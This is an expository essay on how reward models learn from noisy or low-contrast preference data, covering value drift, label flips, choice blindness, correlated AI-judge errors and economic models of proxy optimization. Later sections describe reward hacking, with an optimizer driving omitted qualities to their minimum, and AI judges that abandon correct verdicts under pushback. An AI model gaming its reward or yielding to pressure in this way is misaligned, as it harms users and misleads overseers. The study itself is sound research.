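A reward model learns about a criterion from pairs of answers that differ on it. Suppose, as a simplification, that each answer's score is a weighted sum of how well it does on each criterion. The difference between two scores is then

r(A) − r(B) = w₁(A₁ − B₁) + w₂(A₂ − B₂) + …

where A₁ and B₁ are the two answers' levels on the first criterion, and w₁ is its learned weight. If a rater prefers A, and the model had given that choice a probability of P, the training program changes w₁ in proportion to

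(1 − P) × (A₁ − B₁)

If the answers are equal on the first criterion, its weight stays the same, no matter how easily a rater could have judged that criterion.

Coherence, for example, hardly varied in HelpSteer2. It varied more in the dataset's predecessor, HelpSteer, where its correlation with helpfulness was 0.63. That correlation fell to 0.50 in HelpSteer2, which Wang and colleagues attribute to the lack of variation. The correlation between correctness and helpfulness rose from 0.85 in HelpSteer to 0.94 in HelpSteer2.

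A lack of contrast does little harm when both answers are good, but it is a problem when they share a fault. If both replies to the savings question were far too confident, a rater would still have to prefer one, and the reward model would learn nothing about overconfidence from that choice. Wang and colleagues always took the two answers from different sources, which should help, but different models can have the same fault.

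In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tested how training changes the values that models express. They used four base models: Llama 3 with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters, and Qwen 3 with 4 billion and 8 billion. They fine-tuned each model to imitate example answers, called demonstrations, and then trained it on preference data.

To measure values, they wrote 550 questions based on real users' prompts about 11 contested topics, such as immigration and abortion. At many points during training, the models answered each question five times. GPT-4o then estimated the probability that each answer supported, opposed or was neutral toward the topic, and the researchers averaged these probabilities. They defined two measures:

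- Drift magnitude is the change in the average probability of a stance between the start and end of a training stage.
- Drift time is the fraction of the stage that passes before this probability gets close to its highest or lowest point.

Fine-tuning on demonstrations set most of the models' values. When the smaller Llama model was trained on WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, its probability of taking a neutral stance on immigration rose by 0.38 and came close to its peak within the first 9% of training. When the same model was trained on Alpaca, a set of machine-written instructions and answers, its probability of a neutral stance rose by only 0.01, while its probability of a supportive stance rose by 0.15. These results reflect the data. About 72% of the relevant examples in WildChat were neutral, often because the chatbot had refused to take a position, while 67% of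 those in Alpaca were supportive. Both datasets were built mainly to teach models to follow instructions.

Bhatia and colleagues then trained the models on UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF, two popular preference datasets, and reported minimal or no drift. This slightly overstates the result, because training on UltraFeedback with one method raised support for climate action by 0.27, but most of the shifts they list for that dataset are below 0.15.

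They attribute this to a small value gap, meaning the preferred and rejected answers expressed much the same values. They measured the gap as the distance between the two answers' stance probabilities. It is zero if the probabilities are identical, and about 1.4 if one answer clearly supports what the other clearly opposes. In both datasets, the gap was very small for most pairs, and the answers differed mainly in style, such as length and tone.

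To test this explanation, the researchers created pairs with a large gap. They took 9,453 prompts from the two datasets and had another model write two answers to each, one supporting a position and one opposing it. In one version of the data they marked the supporting answer as preferred, and in the other they marked the opposing answer.

They compared three training methods. PPO is the method InstructGPT used, with a reward model and a penalty for drift. DPO adjusts the policy directly on the preferred and rejected answers, without a separate reward model. SimPO does this too, but without comparing the policy to its starting version, and it makes little further change once the preferred answer is ahead by a set margin. For the smaller Llama model fine-tuned on WildChat, the probability of the preferred stance changed as follows:

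| Topic and preferred stance | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration, support | 0.00 | +0.53 | +0.15 |
| Immigration, oppose | +0.08 | +0.46 | +0.02 |
| Abortion, support | −0.01 | +0.84 | +0.43 |
| Abortion, oppose | +0.01 | +0.90 | 0.00 |

Preference data with a large value gap can therefore greatly change the values a model expresses, but the result depends on the training method. Bhatia and colleagues attribute PPO's small shifts to its penalty, and weakening the penalty allowed larger shifts. However, they also used a learning rate (which controls the size of each adjustment) 20 times as high for DPO as for the other two methods, which may explain part of DPO's lead. PPO also had much larger effects on one of the other fine-tuned models, raising opposition by 0.35 on abortion and by 0.54 on progressive economic and social policies.

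These experiments measured positions on contested issues, and training may affect honesty or concern for a user's welfare differently. UltraFeedback's overall scores include ratings for honesty and truthfulness, so its preferred and rejected answers may differ more in those qualities than in their positions on immigration. The importance of demonstrations still limits the easy-to-judge account, because a model can learn a value by imitating good examples even if raters' choices never reward it.

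Even when two answers differ in their values, the rater's choice may not reveal which value mattered. Buyl and colleagues had GPT-4o compare pairs from two safety datasets on 21 principles. The principles favored different answers in only 15–20% of pairs. In the rest, every principle that separated the answers favored the same one, or no principle separated them. If one answer is both kinder and more accurate, a reward model can predict the rater's choice from kindness alone and learn little about accuracy.

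### What people ask about

A dataset can also contain few conversations in which a particular value is relevant. Obi, Pant and colleagues (2024), in *Value Imprint*, examined this in HH-RLHF. They developed seven categories of values from academic literature on ethics and related fields, and five researchers sorted 6,501 examples into them:

| Category | Share of examples |
|---|---|
| Information seeking | 36.96% |
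| Wisdom and knowledge | 30.75% |
| Duty and accountability | 9.52% |
| Civility and tolerance | 7.61% |
| Empathy and helpfulness | 6.09% |
| Well-being and peace | 5.94% |
| Justice, human and animal rights | 3.12% |

These categories mostly describe what the user asked about. Obi and colleagues filed a question about losing ten pounds quickly under well-being and one about buying a slave under justice. The savings question might well count as information seeking, although its two answers differ in honesty and in how well they serve the user. The audit therefore shows which subjects are common but probably understates how often a rater's choice involves honesty or welfare.

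The researchers also trained a classifier to label all of HH-RLHF, and found almost identical shares of each value among preferred and rejected answers. This is weak evidence of a small value gap, because the method made such a result likely. The classifier labeled each conversation together with its answer, but processed at most 128 tokens (about 100 words). The preferred and rejected versions have the same opening, so in longer conversations it may have processed the same text for both.

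A value can be rare for reasons other than being hard to judge. After practicing with the categories, the five researchers labeled 200 examples independently and agreed closely, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.85. The classifier did best on justice, the rarest category, with an F1 score of 0.88, compared with 0.65 on well-being and 0.63 on empathy. (F1 combines the share of relevant examples a classifier finds with the share of its labels that are right, and 1 is perfect.) Recognizing that a conversation is about justice is easier than deciding which answer is more just, but the audit gives no reason to think that justice is rare because raters struggle with it.

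Preference data may leave out values such as justice simply because people rarely ask chatbots about them. About 1% or fewer of the prompts for InstructGPT's reward model asked for a moral judgment. Djuhera and colleagues found that information seeking made up 37–51% of each of four general preference datasets, while tasks such as planning and role-playing made up 2–6% each.

A small share of a large dataset can still contain a useful number of examples. The classifier put 1.76% of HH-RLHF, or about 3,000 pairs, under justice. HelpSteer2-Preference contains only 7,118 pairs, and its creators used it to train a reward model that ranked first on RewardBench at the time. Whether 3,000 pairs are enough depends on how varied they are and whether the answers in each pair differ in fairness.

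Developers sometimes deliberately remove answers that would have let raters express a value such as fairness. Before raters saw the HelpSteer3-Preference data, Wang and colleagues filtered out potentially unsafe material, including answers with bias and stereotypes. This spares raters from reading offensive text and makes the dataset safer to publish, but it also removes pairs in which a rater could have chosen a fair answer over a prejudiced one.

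## What label noise does to a reward model

Even after selection, a pair of answers can have the wrong preference recorded, perhaps because the rater clicked the wrong button, missed a false claim or guessed. Such errors are called label noise, and the flip rate is the share of comparisons in which the recorded preference is the reverse of the true one. Label noise can shrink every learned weight equally or shrink some much more than others, depending on which choices the errors affect, so it does not automatically favor qualities that are easy to judge.

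### How reversed choices change the weights

Suppose a rater prefers Answer A with probability p, and the record reverses the preference with probability f. The record can then show A because the rater preferred A and the record is right, or because the rater preferred B and the record is wrong:

P(A recorded) = (1 − f) × p + f × (1 − p) = f + (1 − 2f) × p

*Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) builds its analysis on this formula. With no flips, the recorded probability equals the true one. At a flip rate of 50%, the record shows A as preferred half the time whatever the rater thinks, so it contains no information about the rater's preference.

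When the score difference d is small, the Bradley-Terry formula gives a preference probability of about 1/2 + d/4. Flipping each label with probability f changes this to about 1/2 + (1 − 2f) × d/4, the probability for a score difference of (1 − 2f) × d. A reward model that fits the recorded choices therefore learns this smaller difference instead of d. If the score is a weighted sum of criteria, every weight is multiplied by 1 − 2f.

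Suppose a reward model trained on perfect labels would give accuracy and long-term benefit to the user a weight of 1 each. A flip rate of 20% on all pairs reduces both weights to 0.6. Their ratio stays at 1 to 1, so the model still ranks answers correctly, but with smaller gaps between the scores.

Suppose raters get 5% of pairs wrong when the answers differ in accuracy and 35% wrong when they differ in benefit. The weights become 0.9 and 0.3, so the reward model gives accuracy three times as much weight as benefit, although the raters consider them equally important.

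Having more people judge each pair reduces the noise, whereas collecting more pairs of the same kind only makes the estimates of the 0.9 and the 0.3 more precise. If three raters err independently, their majority is wrong only when at least two of them are, which happens with probability 3f² − 2f³. Voting cuts the flip rate from 5% to about 0.7% for accuracy, but only from 35% to about 28% for benefit, and the ratio falls to about 2.3 to 1. Even with 25 raters, the majority would be wrong on about 6% of the benefit pairs.

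| Errors in the labels | Weight of accuracy | Weight of benefit | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 1 to 1 |
| 20% on all pairs | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1 to 1 |
| 5% on accuracy pairs, 35% on benefit pairs | 0.9 | 0.3 | 3 to 1 |
| The same, after a vote of three independent raters | 0.99 | 0.44 | 2.3 to 1 |
| The same vote, if all three make the same errors about benefit | 0.99 | 0.3 | 3.3 to 1 |

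These figures assume small score differences, and the tilt toward accuracy is larger when one answer is clearly better. If every well-informed rater would choose the same answer, the recorded probability is 1 − f, and the learned score difference cannot exceed log((1 − f)/f). That limit is 2.9 for accuracy and 0.6 for benefit, a ratio of nearly 5 to 1. In a simulation by Wang and colleagues, ordinary reward-model training settled at a probability of 1 − f.

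Noise also increases the amount of data needed to train a reward model. Random error in an estimate falls only with the square root of the number of comparisons, so detecting a signal one third as strong with the same reliability takes about nine times as many comparisons. In a small dataset, the benefit signal might be undetectable.

In *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, Im and Li (2025) prove a related result for DPO and similar methods. If the data separate the two kinds of preference clearly and include enough examples, the trained model makes almost no ranking errors, even at fairly high flip rates. If the separation is poor or the noise is heavy, the number of examples needed rises sharply. The proof covers a limited period of training and assumes that the model's internal representations cluster around two directions, so it shows the general pattern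 but can't be used to calculate how many examples a real dataset needs.

### Misjudging a quality and overlooking it

A criterion that is harder to judge may have a higher flip rate, depending on what raters do when they are unsure.

Consider a rater who judges accuracy precisely but forms only a rough impression of benefit, too high for some answers and too low for others. This rater takes the impression at face value and prefers Answer A if the following sum is positive:

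w₁ × (difference in accuracy) + w₂ × (difference in benefit + error)

A rater's error about benefit can reverse the choice between two answers that differ in benefit. It can also do so when they differ only in accuracy, because the rater imagines a difference in benefit that isn't there. The error adds randomness to the whole choice, so it shrinks the learned weights on benefit and accuracy alike. Suppose that the rater judges accuracy perfectly, that the true weights are both 1, and that the true differences in benefit and the errors about them each have a standard deviation of 1. Both learned weights then fall to roughly 0.85.

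A more cautious rater knows that the impression is unreliable and discounts it. Since the errors are as large as the true differences, the best estimate of the benefit is half the impression. The learned weights are then roughly 0.95 for accuracy and 0.48 for benefit, a ratio of 2 to 1. This rater picks the better answer more often than one who trusts every impression fully, but the record doesn't show whether the rater was unsure about benefit or indifferent to it.

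Overlooking a quality also produces a tilt. A rater who misses the difference in 70% of the benefit pairs, and guesses on those, gets 35% of all benefit pairs wrong, as in the 3 to 1 case. Their choices about accuracy don't suffer, because they have no mistaken impression of benefit to sway them.

Raters probably often discount or overlook qualities, as the students in Hsee's experiment did with the size of a dictionary. A developer could test this by writing pairs of responses that differ on only one known criterion, such as accuracy or benefit. Raters' error rates should be clearly higher on the benefit pairs than on the accuracy pairs if they discount or overlook benefit, and similar if they take rough impressions at face value.

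### Errors that raters share

Voting works only to the extent that raters make different mistakes. If three raters all believe the false tax claim in the savings example, voting won't correct the mistake. Voting can even make a tilt worse. Suppose errors about accuracy are independent, but all three raters make the same errors about benefit, perhaps because they all mistake a firm recommendation for a helpful one. Voting then nearly eliminates the errors about accuracy but leaves the error rate for benefit at 35%, so the ratio rises from 3 to 1 to about 3.3 to 1.

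Random errors also affect a reward model differently from a shared bias. If raters mistakenly favor firm answers about as often as they mistakenly reject them, the errors cancel and firmness gains no weight. But if most raters slightly prefer firmness, the reward model learns to reward it, and more data makes it learn that preference more precisely. *On Training in Imagination* (2026) proves a similar limit for reinforcement learning, where averaging over more attempts reduces the random error in training but does not remove a systematic bias in the reward.

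Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that similar working conditions could bias many raters in the same way. Some raters may switch between comparing answers and labeling disturbing material, and prolonged stress might lead them to favor answers that quickly and strongly validate a user's feelings. If such effects varied randomly around a rater's normal judgment, they would average out, but a lasting shift in one direction would remain even if each rater worked independently. They propose a way to test this hypothesis but have not measured the effect, and most public evidence of strain comes from content moderation rather than from comparing chatbot answers.

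AI judges, language models that take the place of human raters, provide better measurements of shared error. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, calculate how many independent judges would provide as much information as n judges whose errors are correlated:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

Here ρ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. Hossain and colleagues created ten judges by giving each of five open-weight models two prompts. The correlation was 0.21, which makes the ten equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. Three leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were far more accurate, choosing the reference answer in 91–93% of pairs, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, which makes the three equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. They made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would have by chance.

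Wrong reference answers may account for some of that overlap, since three perfect judges would all appear to err on every mislabeled pair. To test this, Hossain and colleagues reversed up to 10% of the reference labels, and the correlation among the ten open-weight judges barely changed. But those judges made many errors of their own, so the test is weaker evidence about the leading models.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found a similar pattern in a task with simpler answers, where models judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The majority verdict of 100 people served as the correct answer. Nine models from seven families were equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. The best single model was right 71.8% of the time, and the majority of the nine was right 72.0% of the time. If the models had erred independently, the expected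 figure would have been 94%. Established methods of weighting the votes closed at most 11% of that gap, even with access to the correct answers. Kohli's estimate for human annotators is higher, at 4.0 to 5.8 independent judges depending on the dataset. People's errors therefore seem to overlap less than the models' do, although the people also supplied the correct answers.

### A test of choice blindness

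In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tested whether raters notice a wrong label when they have to explain it. Fifty people recruited online each compared 20 pairs of chatbot answers from HH-RLHF. After half of their choices, they had to explain their decision on a new page that showed only one answer, under the words "You selected this response as the better one." Four times per person, the page showed the answer they had rejected.

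The participants failed to report 91% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 reported none. One participant had chosen an answer that linked the name "morning star" to the planet Venus. After the swap, the page showed the other answer, which wrongly called Lucifer a planet, and the participant praised it for providing "specific and accurate information."

The explanations suggest that people were less confused than the 91% implies:

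| What the explanation contained | Share of swaps |
|---|---|
| A report that this was not the chosen answer | 9% |
| Reasons that fit the answer the person had originally chosen | 34.5% |
| Reasons that fit the swapped answer | 21% |
| Only general praise | 35.5% |

About a third of the explanations still described the original answer, so some people may have remembered their reasons without noticing that the text had changed. Others may have noticed and said nothing. Either way, an explanation that sounds reasonable does not show that the label beside it is right.

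The 91% is not a flip rate, though, because the experimenter made the swaps and the participants' original clicks could all have been sound. The page also hid the other answer, whereas professional rating tools often show both. The participants' choices matched the existing HH-RLHF labels only 56.1% of the time, which is better evidence of noise, but the disagreements include real differences in taste as well as mistakes by either group.

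Wu also ran a version of the test on 15 AI judges. Each model chose between two answers and explained its choice, and Wu then calmly told it in a follow-up message that it had chosen the other answer. Nine models accepted the false statement at most 1.5% of the time, while the other six accepted it in 4% to 33% of cases. Most models could detect the error easily because their own explanation was still in the conversation. When the first reply contained only the choice, acceptance rose significantly in four models; in DeepSeek-R1, it rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. Six models still rejected the false statement almost every time.

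Pressure had a much greater effect. In a separate test, the follow-up message described the model's choice correctly but said the other answer was much better and asked the model to reconsider. The median model switched 91.4% of the time, based on 13 of the 15 models because a coding error spoiled the test for the other two. AI judges that produce training data usually give one verdict without being challenged, so this result matters mainly when a developer has judges debate or review each other's decisions. The 15 models, which include GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, are also weaker than the best judges available in late 2026.

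### Training on deliberately reversed labels

Wu reversed randomly chosen training labels in HH-RLHF to see how wrong labels affect a reward model. Reversing 16.3% of the labels halved the average gap between the scores of preferred and rejected answers in a model with 86 million parameters. In a model with 2 billion parameters, halving the gap took 32.6%.

The factor 1 − 2f predicts that a small gap will halve at 25% label noise. Larger gaps halve at lower noise levels, and a true gap of three points would halve at about 15%. The result for the smaller model fits this range, but the larger model tolerated more noise than the formula predicts, so the formula is only a rough guide to real networks.

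Accuracy on new pairs showed little of the damage. In the smaller model, it fell by 0.9 percentage points when Wu reversed 10% of the labels and by 4.5 points at 30%. Accuracy depends only on which answer scores higher, and if fewer than half of the labels are wrong, most still favor the right answer. A developer who checks only accuracy could therefore miss a large loss of signal. Wu could detect even 10% noise by comparing several trained models with a clean reference, which developers rarely have.

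Wu then used each reward model to pick the best of up to 64 answers to each of 200 prompts, and scored the picks with the model trained on the unaltered labels. By that model's scores, the answers improved by 0.335 points when it also did the picking, but did not improve when the picking was done by a model trained with 50% of labels reversed. Yet the scores from every noisy model kept rising as the number of answers grew.

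The noise also changed how much the scores depended on answer length. The ordinary (Pearson) correlation between an answer's length and its score rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.29 at 30% noise, then fell to 0.15 at 50%. Wu reports a rise from 0.16 to 0.39 at 50% noise, but the 0.39 is a rank correlation, so the two figures are not comparable.

The increase up to 30% still matters because, under the formula, uniform noise should leave the relative weights unchanged. The formula assumes that the reward model has enough data and training to learn every criterion. In practice, noise probably hides subtle patterns first, while length remains easy to learn. Uniform noise can therefore favor qualities that the reward model detects easily, whether or not raters can judge them easily. At 50%, the labels contain no information about preferences, so any ordering by length must come from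 the model or its training.

Which labels are wrong may matter as much as how many. Wu reversed the labels on either the 30% of pairs with the largest score gaps (the clear pairs) or the 30% with the smallest (the close pairs). Reversing the clear pairs left most of the signal intact, but reversing the close pairs nearly destroyed it. In the smaller model, reversing the close pairs changed the order of 40% of the test pairs, compared with 23% for the clear pairs. Raters presumably make most of their mistakes on close pairs, so an average flip rate may understate the damage.

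This result is surprising because clear pairs should matter more in a simple weighted sum. Their answers differ more, so a reversed label moves the weights further in the wrong direction. Wu argues that close pairs drive much of a reward model's learning, but the experiment did not test that explanation. It also reversed every pair in the chosen group, a systematic error that a tired or hurried rater would not produce. The finding needs replication on other datasets before developers rely on it.

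### Safety scores under heavy noise

Noise does not necessarily hit ethical criteria hardest. Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on HelpSteer2 after replacing some of the labels with random ones. They then measured how often it chose the better answer in each category of the RewardBench test:

| Labels replaced at random | Ordinary chat | Difficult chat | Safety | Reasoning |
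|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 94.1% | 72.8% | 89.7% | 80.4% |
| 25% | 93.0% | 67.8% | 88.5% | 72.2% |
| 50% | 89.4% | 63.6% | 87.8% | 61.9% |
| 75% | 87.2% | 54.8% | 74.3% | 72.4% |
| 100% | 54.2% | 44.1% | 48.0% | 66.8% |

Replacing a label with a random one does less damage than reversing it, because the random label is often still in the right direction. The raters used a seven-level scale, so replacing half of the labels reverses only about a fifth of them. With half replaced, the safety score fell by only two points, while the difficult chat score fell by nine. With 75% replaced, safety lost about two fifths of its lead over random guessing, and difficult chat lost about four fifths.

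Afsharrad and colleagues suggest that preferences about safety have a clearer signal. This is plausible, because the first sentence of a response often shows whether it refuses a dangerous request or helps with it. The starting model's earlier training may also have made safety easy to learn, but that training can't be the whole explanation, because the safety score fell to chance when every label was random. The scores are also somewhat erratic, with reasoning improving by ten points as noise rose from 50% to 75%. The experiment shows that a reward model can still learn a moral quality well from noisy labels when that quality is plain in the text. The results for difficult chat may better indicate how noise affects subtler qualities, such as whether advice will serve someone a year later.

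Mistakes about the strength of a preference did little harm. Afsharrad and colleagues moved labels one level up or down the scale, so that "better" might become "slightly better," but never reversed which answer was preferred. Even when they moved every label, the average score stayed at about 84%.

### Noise that depends on the example

Estimates of real label noise vary widely between datasets. In *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026), Pan, Yang and colleagues used a program called Cleanlab to look for probable errors. It flagged 1.4% of the labels in PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, 3.6% in HelpSteer, 39% in HH-RLHF, and 48% in SHP, which comes from Reddit votes.

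These figures are unreliable estimates of how often labels are flipped. Cleanlab flags a label when a trained model confidently predicts a different one, so it can flag a sound choice that rests on something the model doesn't detect. For example, if a rater preferred a plain answer because it would serve the user better in the long run, Cleanlab might flag that choice as an error. The estimate also depends on the method. The three leading AI judges tested by Hossain and colleagues matched only about 71% of their PKU-SafeRLHF labels, although the two research groups may have used different labels from that dataset.

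Noise probably also varies from pair to pair. Long or confusing answers are harder to read, so they may well produce more errors. *When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) gives each pair its own flip rate f in the formula f + (1 − 2f) × p. The method predicts f from the answers' lengths, how improbable their wording is under a language model, and the current model's scores for them. If the predicted f exceeds 50%, the method treats the rejected answer as the better one.

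This method corrects a tilt in the labels only if the flip rates it predicts are right. None of the three features directly measures whether two answers differ in honesty or long-term benefit. If raters overlook long-term benefit in short, clearly written answers, the method may treat their labels as reliable. Xu and colleagues' theoretical guarantee requires an accurate model of the flips.

Correcting for label noise under a wrong assumption can be worse than not correcting for it. In *Learning Where It Matters*, Cho, Kim and Kim (2026) reversed labels either at random or by length, so that the length-based reversals favored shorter answers. When they reversed at least 20% of labels by length, a noise-correction method called Dr. DPO ranked new pairs less accurately than ordinary DPO. Their own method doesn't estimate the noise. It gives less weight to pairs whose ranking gets worse when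 they slightly disturb the model. This method was the most accurate in both tests, but it may also give less weight to pairs that differ in some subtle value, because those rankings may be easy to disturb too.

### What correction methods assume

The simplest correction reverses the flip formula. For small score differences and a known flip rate of 20%, this means dividing every weight by 0.6, which restores the right scale if the noise is uniform. But in the case with weights of 0.9 and 0.3, it produces 1.5 and 0.5, still a ratio of 3 to 1. To correct the ratio, a developer would need separate flip rates for accuracy and benefit.

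Wang and colleagues build the correction into the training of the reward model. Their method requires only an estimate of the flip rate that is at least as high as the true rate. If the rate varies between examples, the estimate must be at least as high as the highest rate among them. In one test, they reversed an extra 40% of the labels in a set of summaries, trained reward models on those labels, and used each one to choose the best of 20 summaries. Another AI judge preferred the summary chosen by the corrected reward model to the starting model's usual output 77.5% of the time, compared with 69.1% for the reward model trained in the ordinary way.

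The mathematical guarantee assumes that every pair has one answer certain to be better, and that each flip rate is below 50%. The first assumption is strong when people hold different values. Suppose 70% of raters would put family first in the savings question and 30% would protect the savings. A correction for 30% noise treats the minority as mistaken and pushes the reward model toward complete confidence in the majority's choice.

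*RE-PO* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) estimates how reliable each rater is. It repeatedly calculates how likely each label is to be correct, updates its reliability estimates, and gives doubtful labels less influence. The method improved results on a common chatbot test by up to 7 percentage points. It assumes that each pair of responses has one true preference, and the proof that it finds each rater's true reliability requires a model whose predicted probabilities already match the true preferences.

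A single reliability figure per rater does not distinguish between criteria, so it cannot show that someone is careless about layout but unusually good at spotting harmful advice. As with filtering by agreement, a rater who notices harm that most others overlook may look unreliable.

Pan and colleagues leave out labels that contradict the labels of similar texts. This makes sense for accidental clicks, but it assumes that similar texts deserve similar scores. Two replies to the savings question could be identical except for one false sentence about tax. A rater who scored them very differently would be right, but the method might discard that judgment as noise.

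Shared bias calls for a different approach. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) describes a method that varies, from question to question, how strongly a recorded choice counts as evidence of which answer is better. The researchers trained models on data with three biased responses and one unbiased response to each question. Their method reached 67.6% accuracy on one dataset and 49.2% on another, while the standard methods reached about 2% and 10% because they had learned the bias in most of their data. The results concern known cognitive biases in questions with a correct answer, which made the improvement measurable.

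Hossain and colleagues recommend checking judges against a small set of trusted examples to learn how accurate they are and which mistakes they share. This could work well for tax claims, which an expert can verify. For judgments of long-term benefit, the trusted examples would have to come from people who know what happened to the user afterward.

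## How optimization enlarges a difference in weights

Uneven label errors can leave a reward model with a weight of 0.9 on accuracy and only 0.3 on long-term benefit to the user, even if raters care about both equally. The effect of these weights on the policy depends on how the two qualities are related. If improving accuracy uses up resources needed for long-term benefit, the policy may badly neglect that benefit. Economists analyzed this kind of trade-off long before chatbots were trained. If more accurate answers also tend to be more beneficial, training can improve both.

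### A worker with two tasks

In 1991 Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom published a model of a worker who divides effort between several tasks, some of which the employer can measure better than others. In one of their examples, a school can easily measure students' test scores but has no good measure of how well they learn to solve problems creatively. A bonus for test scores gives the teacher a reason to spend more time on test preparation, and much of that time will come from teaching creative problem solving.

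The school can't offer a matching bonus for creative problem-solving, because it has nothing reliable to base the bonus on. It can only choose how strongly to reward test scores. In the simplest version of the model, where the teacher doesn't mind risk, the best bonus for each extra hour of test preparation is

best bonus = B₁ − s × B₂

Here B₁ is the value to the school of another hour of test preparation, B₂ is the value of another hour of creative work, and s is the number of creative hours that each extra hour of test preparation displaces. Suppose both kinds of hour are worth $30. If an hour of test preparation displaces half an hour of creative work, the best bonus is $15. If it displaces a full hour, the best bonus is zero, and the school should pay a fixed salary. When test scores are a noisy measure of effort and the teacher dislikes risk, the best bonus is lower still.

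A fixed salary works only if teachers make some effort without a bonus, which Holmström and Milgrom assume. Test preparation could also make creative work easier, in which case s would be negative and the school should pay a larger bonus than B₁.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, apply this to AI by treating a reward function as a contract that leaves things out. A designer may overlook that fetching coffee involves two tasks, getting the coffee and not hurting anyone in the break room. A designer can fairly easily reward a self-driving car for arriving quickly without speeding or crashing, but it is hard to reward the car for making room for other drivers. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that designers should sometimes reward a fast arrival less than they could, or leave an easily measured outcome out of the reward.

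Developers choose what a policy is trained toward, whereas a teacher has their own interests. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that a conflict still arises once the stated reward differs from what people want. The closest equivalent to a teacher's unpaid effort is what the policy learned before the reward model was involved. Bhatia and colleagues found that demonstrations set most of a model's expressed values. A strong penalty for drifting from the starting model would preserve those values, much as a low bonus protects creative teaching.

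### Qualities that the objective omits

The multitask model concerns how much to reward what can be measured. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) examines what happens if an AI keeps optimizing an objective that omits something people value. The paper describes the world by a set of attributes. A person wants more of every attribute, but the AI's objective includes only some of them. Resources are limited, so raising one attribute eventually means lowering another. Each attribute also has a lowest possible value.

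Their first theorem is that if the AI settles on a final state, every omitted attribute is at its lowest possible value. If an omitted attribute were any higher, the state would not be final, because the AI could lower that attribute a little, use the freed resources to raise an attribute that counts, and score better.

They illustrate the model with a system that recommends content. Its designers care about ad revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Total utility is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100. The best state has 5 of each, for a total of 20. If the designers reward only revenue and engagement, and the other two fall to zero, the total is at most 14.1. That is a loss for a platform that started at 18, but a gain for one that started at 10.

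A second theorem gives three conditions under which optimization eventually pushes total utility below any chosen level. The AI must optimize its objective completely, at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough, and going far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or worse than the chosen level.

In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth objects that the last condition may not hold. In Neth's example, the value of a world is its happiness x plus its beauty y, neither of which can be negative, and resources limit 2ˣ + 2ʸ to 20. An optimizer that counts only happiness ends with about 4.25 of it and no beauty. The value of a world that started with 3 of each falls from 6 to 4.25, but the value of a world that started with 2 of each rises from 4 to 4.25. Neth also points out that the theorem excludes any measure of utility with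 a lower bound, although a bad objective can do harm even if there is a limit to how bad things can get.

Neth proposes a simpler condition, Actual Balance. It holds if some omitted feature is above its minimum today and every possible state with that feature at its minimum would be worse than today's. Complete optimization then leaves people worse off than they started. Honesty probably meets this condition, since few people would swap a chatbot that is honest most of the time for a dishonest one with perfect layout.

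These theorems describe where optimization ends, and Neth stresses that they don't describe how quickly it gets there. Developers usually stop well before that point. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show that the AI can raise total utility if it holds the omitted attributes at their current levels, or if people keep revising the objective as conditions change. A divergence penalty is a crude version of the first remedy, because it limits how far the policy's answers drift overall but doesn't protect any particular quality. The second remedy requires people to know how much each attribute currently matters. Neth's more modest suggestion is to stop optimizing when things start getting worse, which still requires somebody to notice the decline.

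### Wang and Huang's distortion index

A reward model seldom ignores a quality completely, and a weight of 0.3 is not zero. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, adapt the multitask model to cover qualities with too little weight as well as those with none. They start from five axioms:

1. The quality of an output has at least two dimensions.
2. The evaluation has fewer dimensions than quality does.
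3. Training works, in the sense that the policy's effort responds to the evaluation.
4. The policy has a fixed budget of effort to divide among the qualities.
5. When an AI agent uses several tools, the tools interact, so the number of qualities grows faster than the number of tools.

Their main result uses only the first four. They also assume that each quality depends only on the effort devoted to it, and that more effort always improves it, with diminishing returns.

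The policy then behaves as if it gave each quality an effective weight:

covered by the evaluation: λ × r + (1 − λ) × w

omitted from the evaluation: (1 − λ) × w

Here w is the quality's true importance and r is its weight in the evaluation. The number λ, between 0 and 1, describes how much the policy's behavior depends on the evaluation rather than on what the developer really wants. Wang and Huang don't claim that a policy calculates any of this. They suggest estimating λ by comparing the policy's behavior with and without an evaluation.

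The distortion index D is the effective weight divided by the true importance. Suppose accuracy and benefit both have an importance of 1, λ is 0.5, and the evaluation gives accuracy a weight of 2 but omits benefit. Since both importances are 1, D equals the effective weight, which is 1.5 for accuracy and 0.5 for benefit.

Wang and Huang prove that omitted qualities get less effort than they would under the right weights. At the policy's best allocation, one more unit of effort adds the same weighted amount wherever it goes, because otherwise shifting effort between qualities would improve the result. If an omitted quality received more effort than it would under the right weights, every covered quality would have to receive more too, because each has gained weight relative to the omitted one. The total would then exceed the budget, which is impossible.

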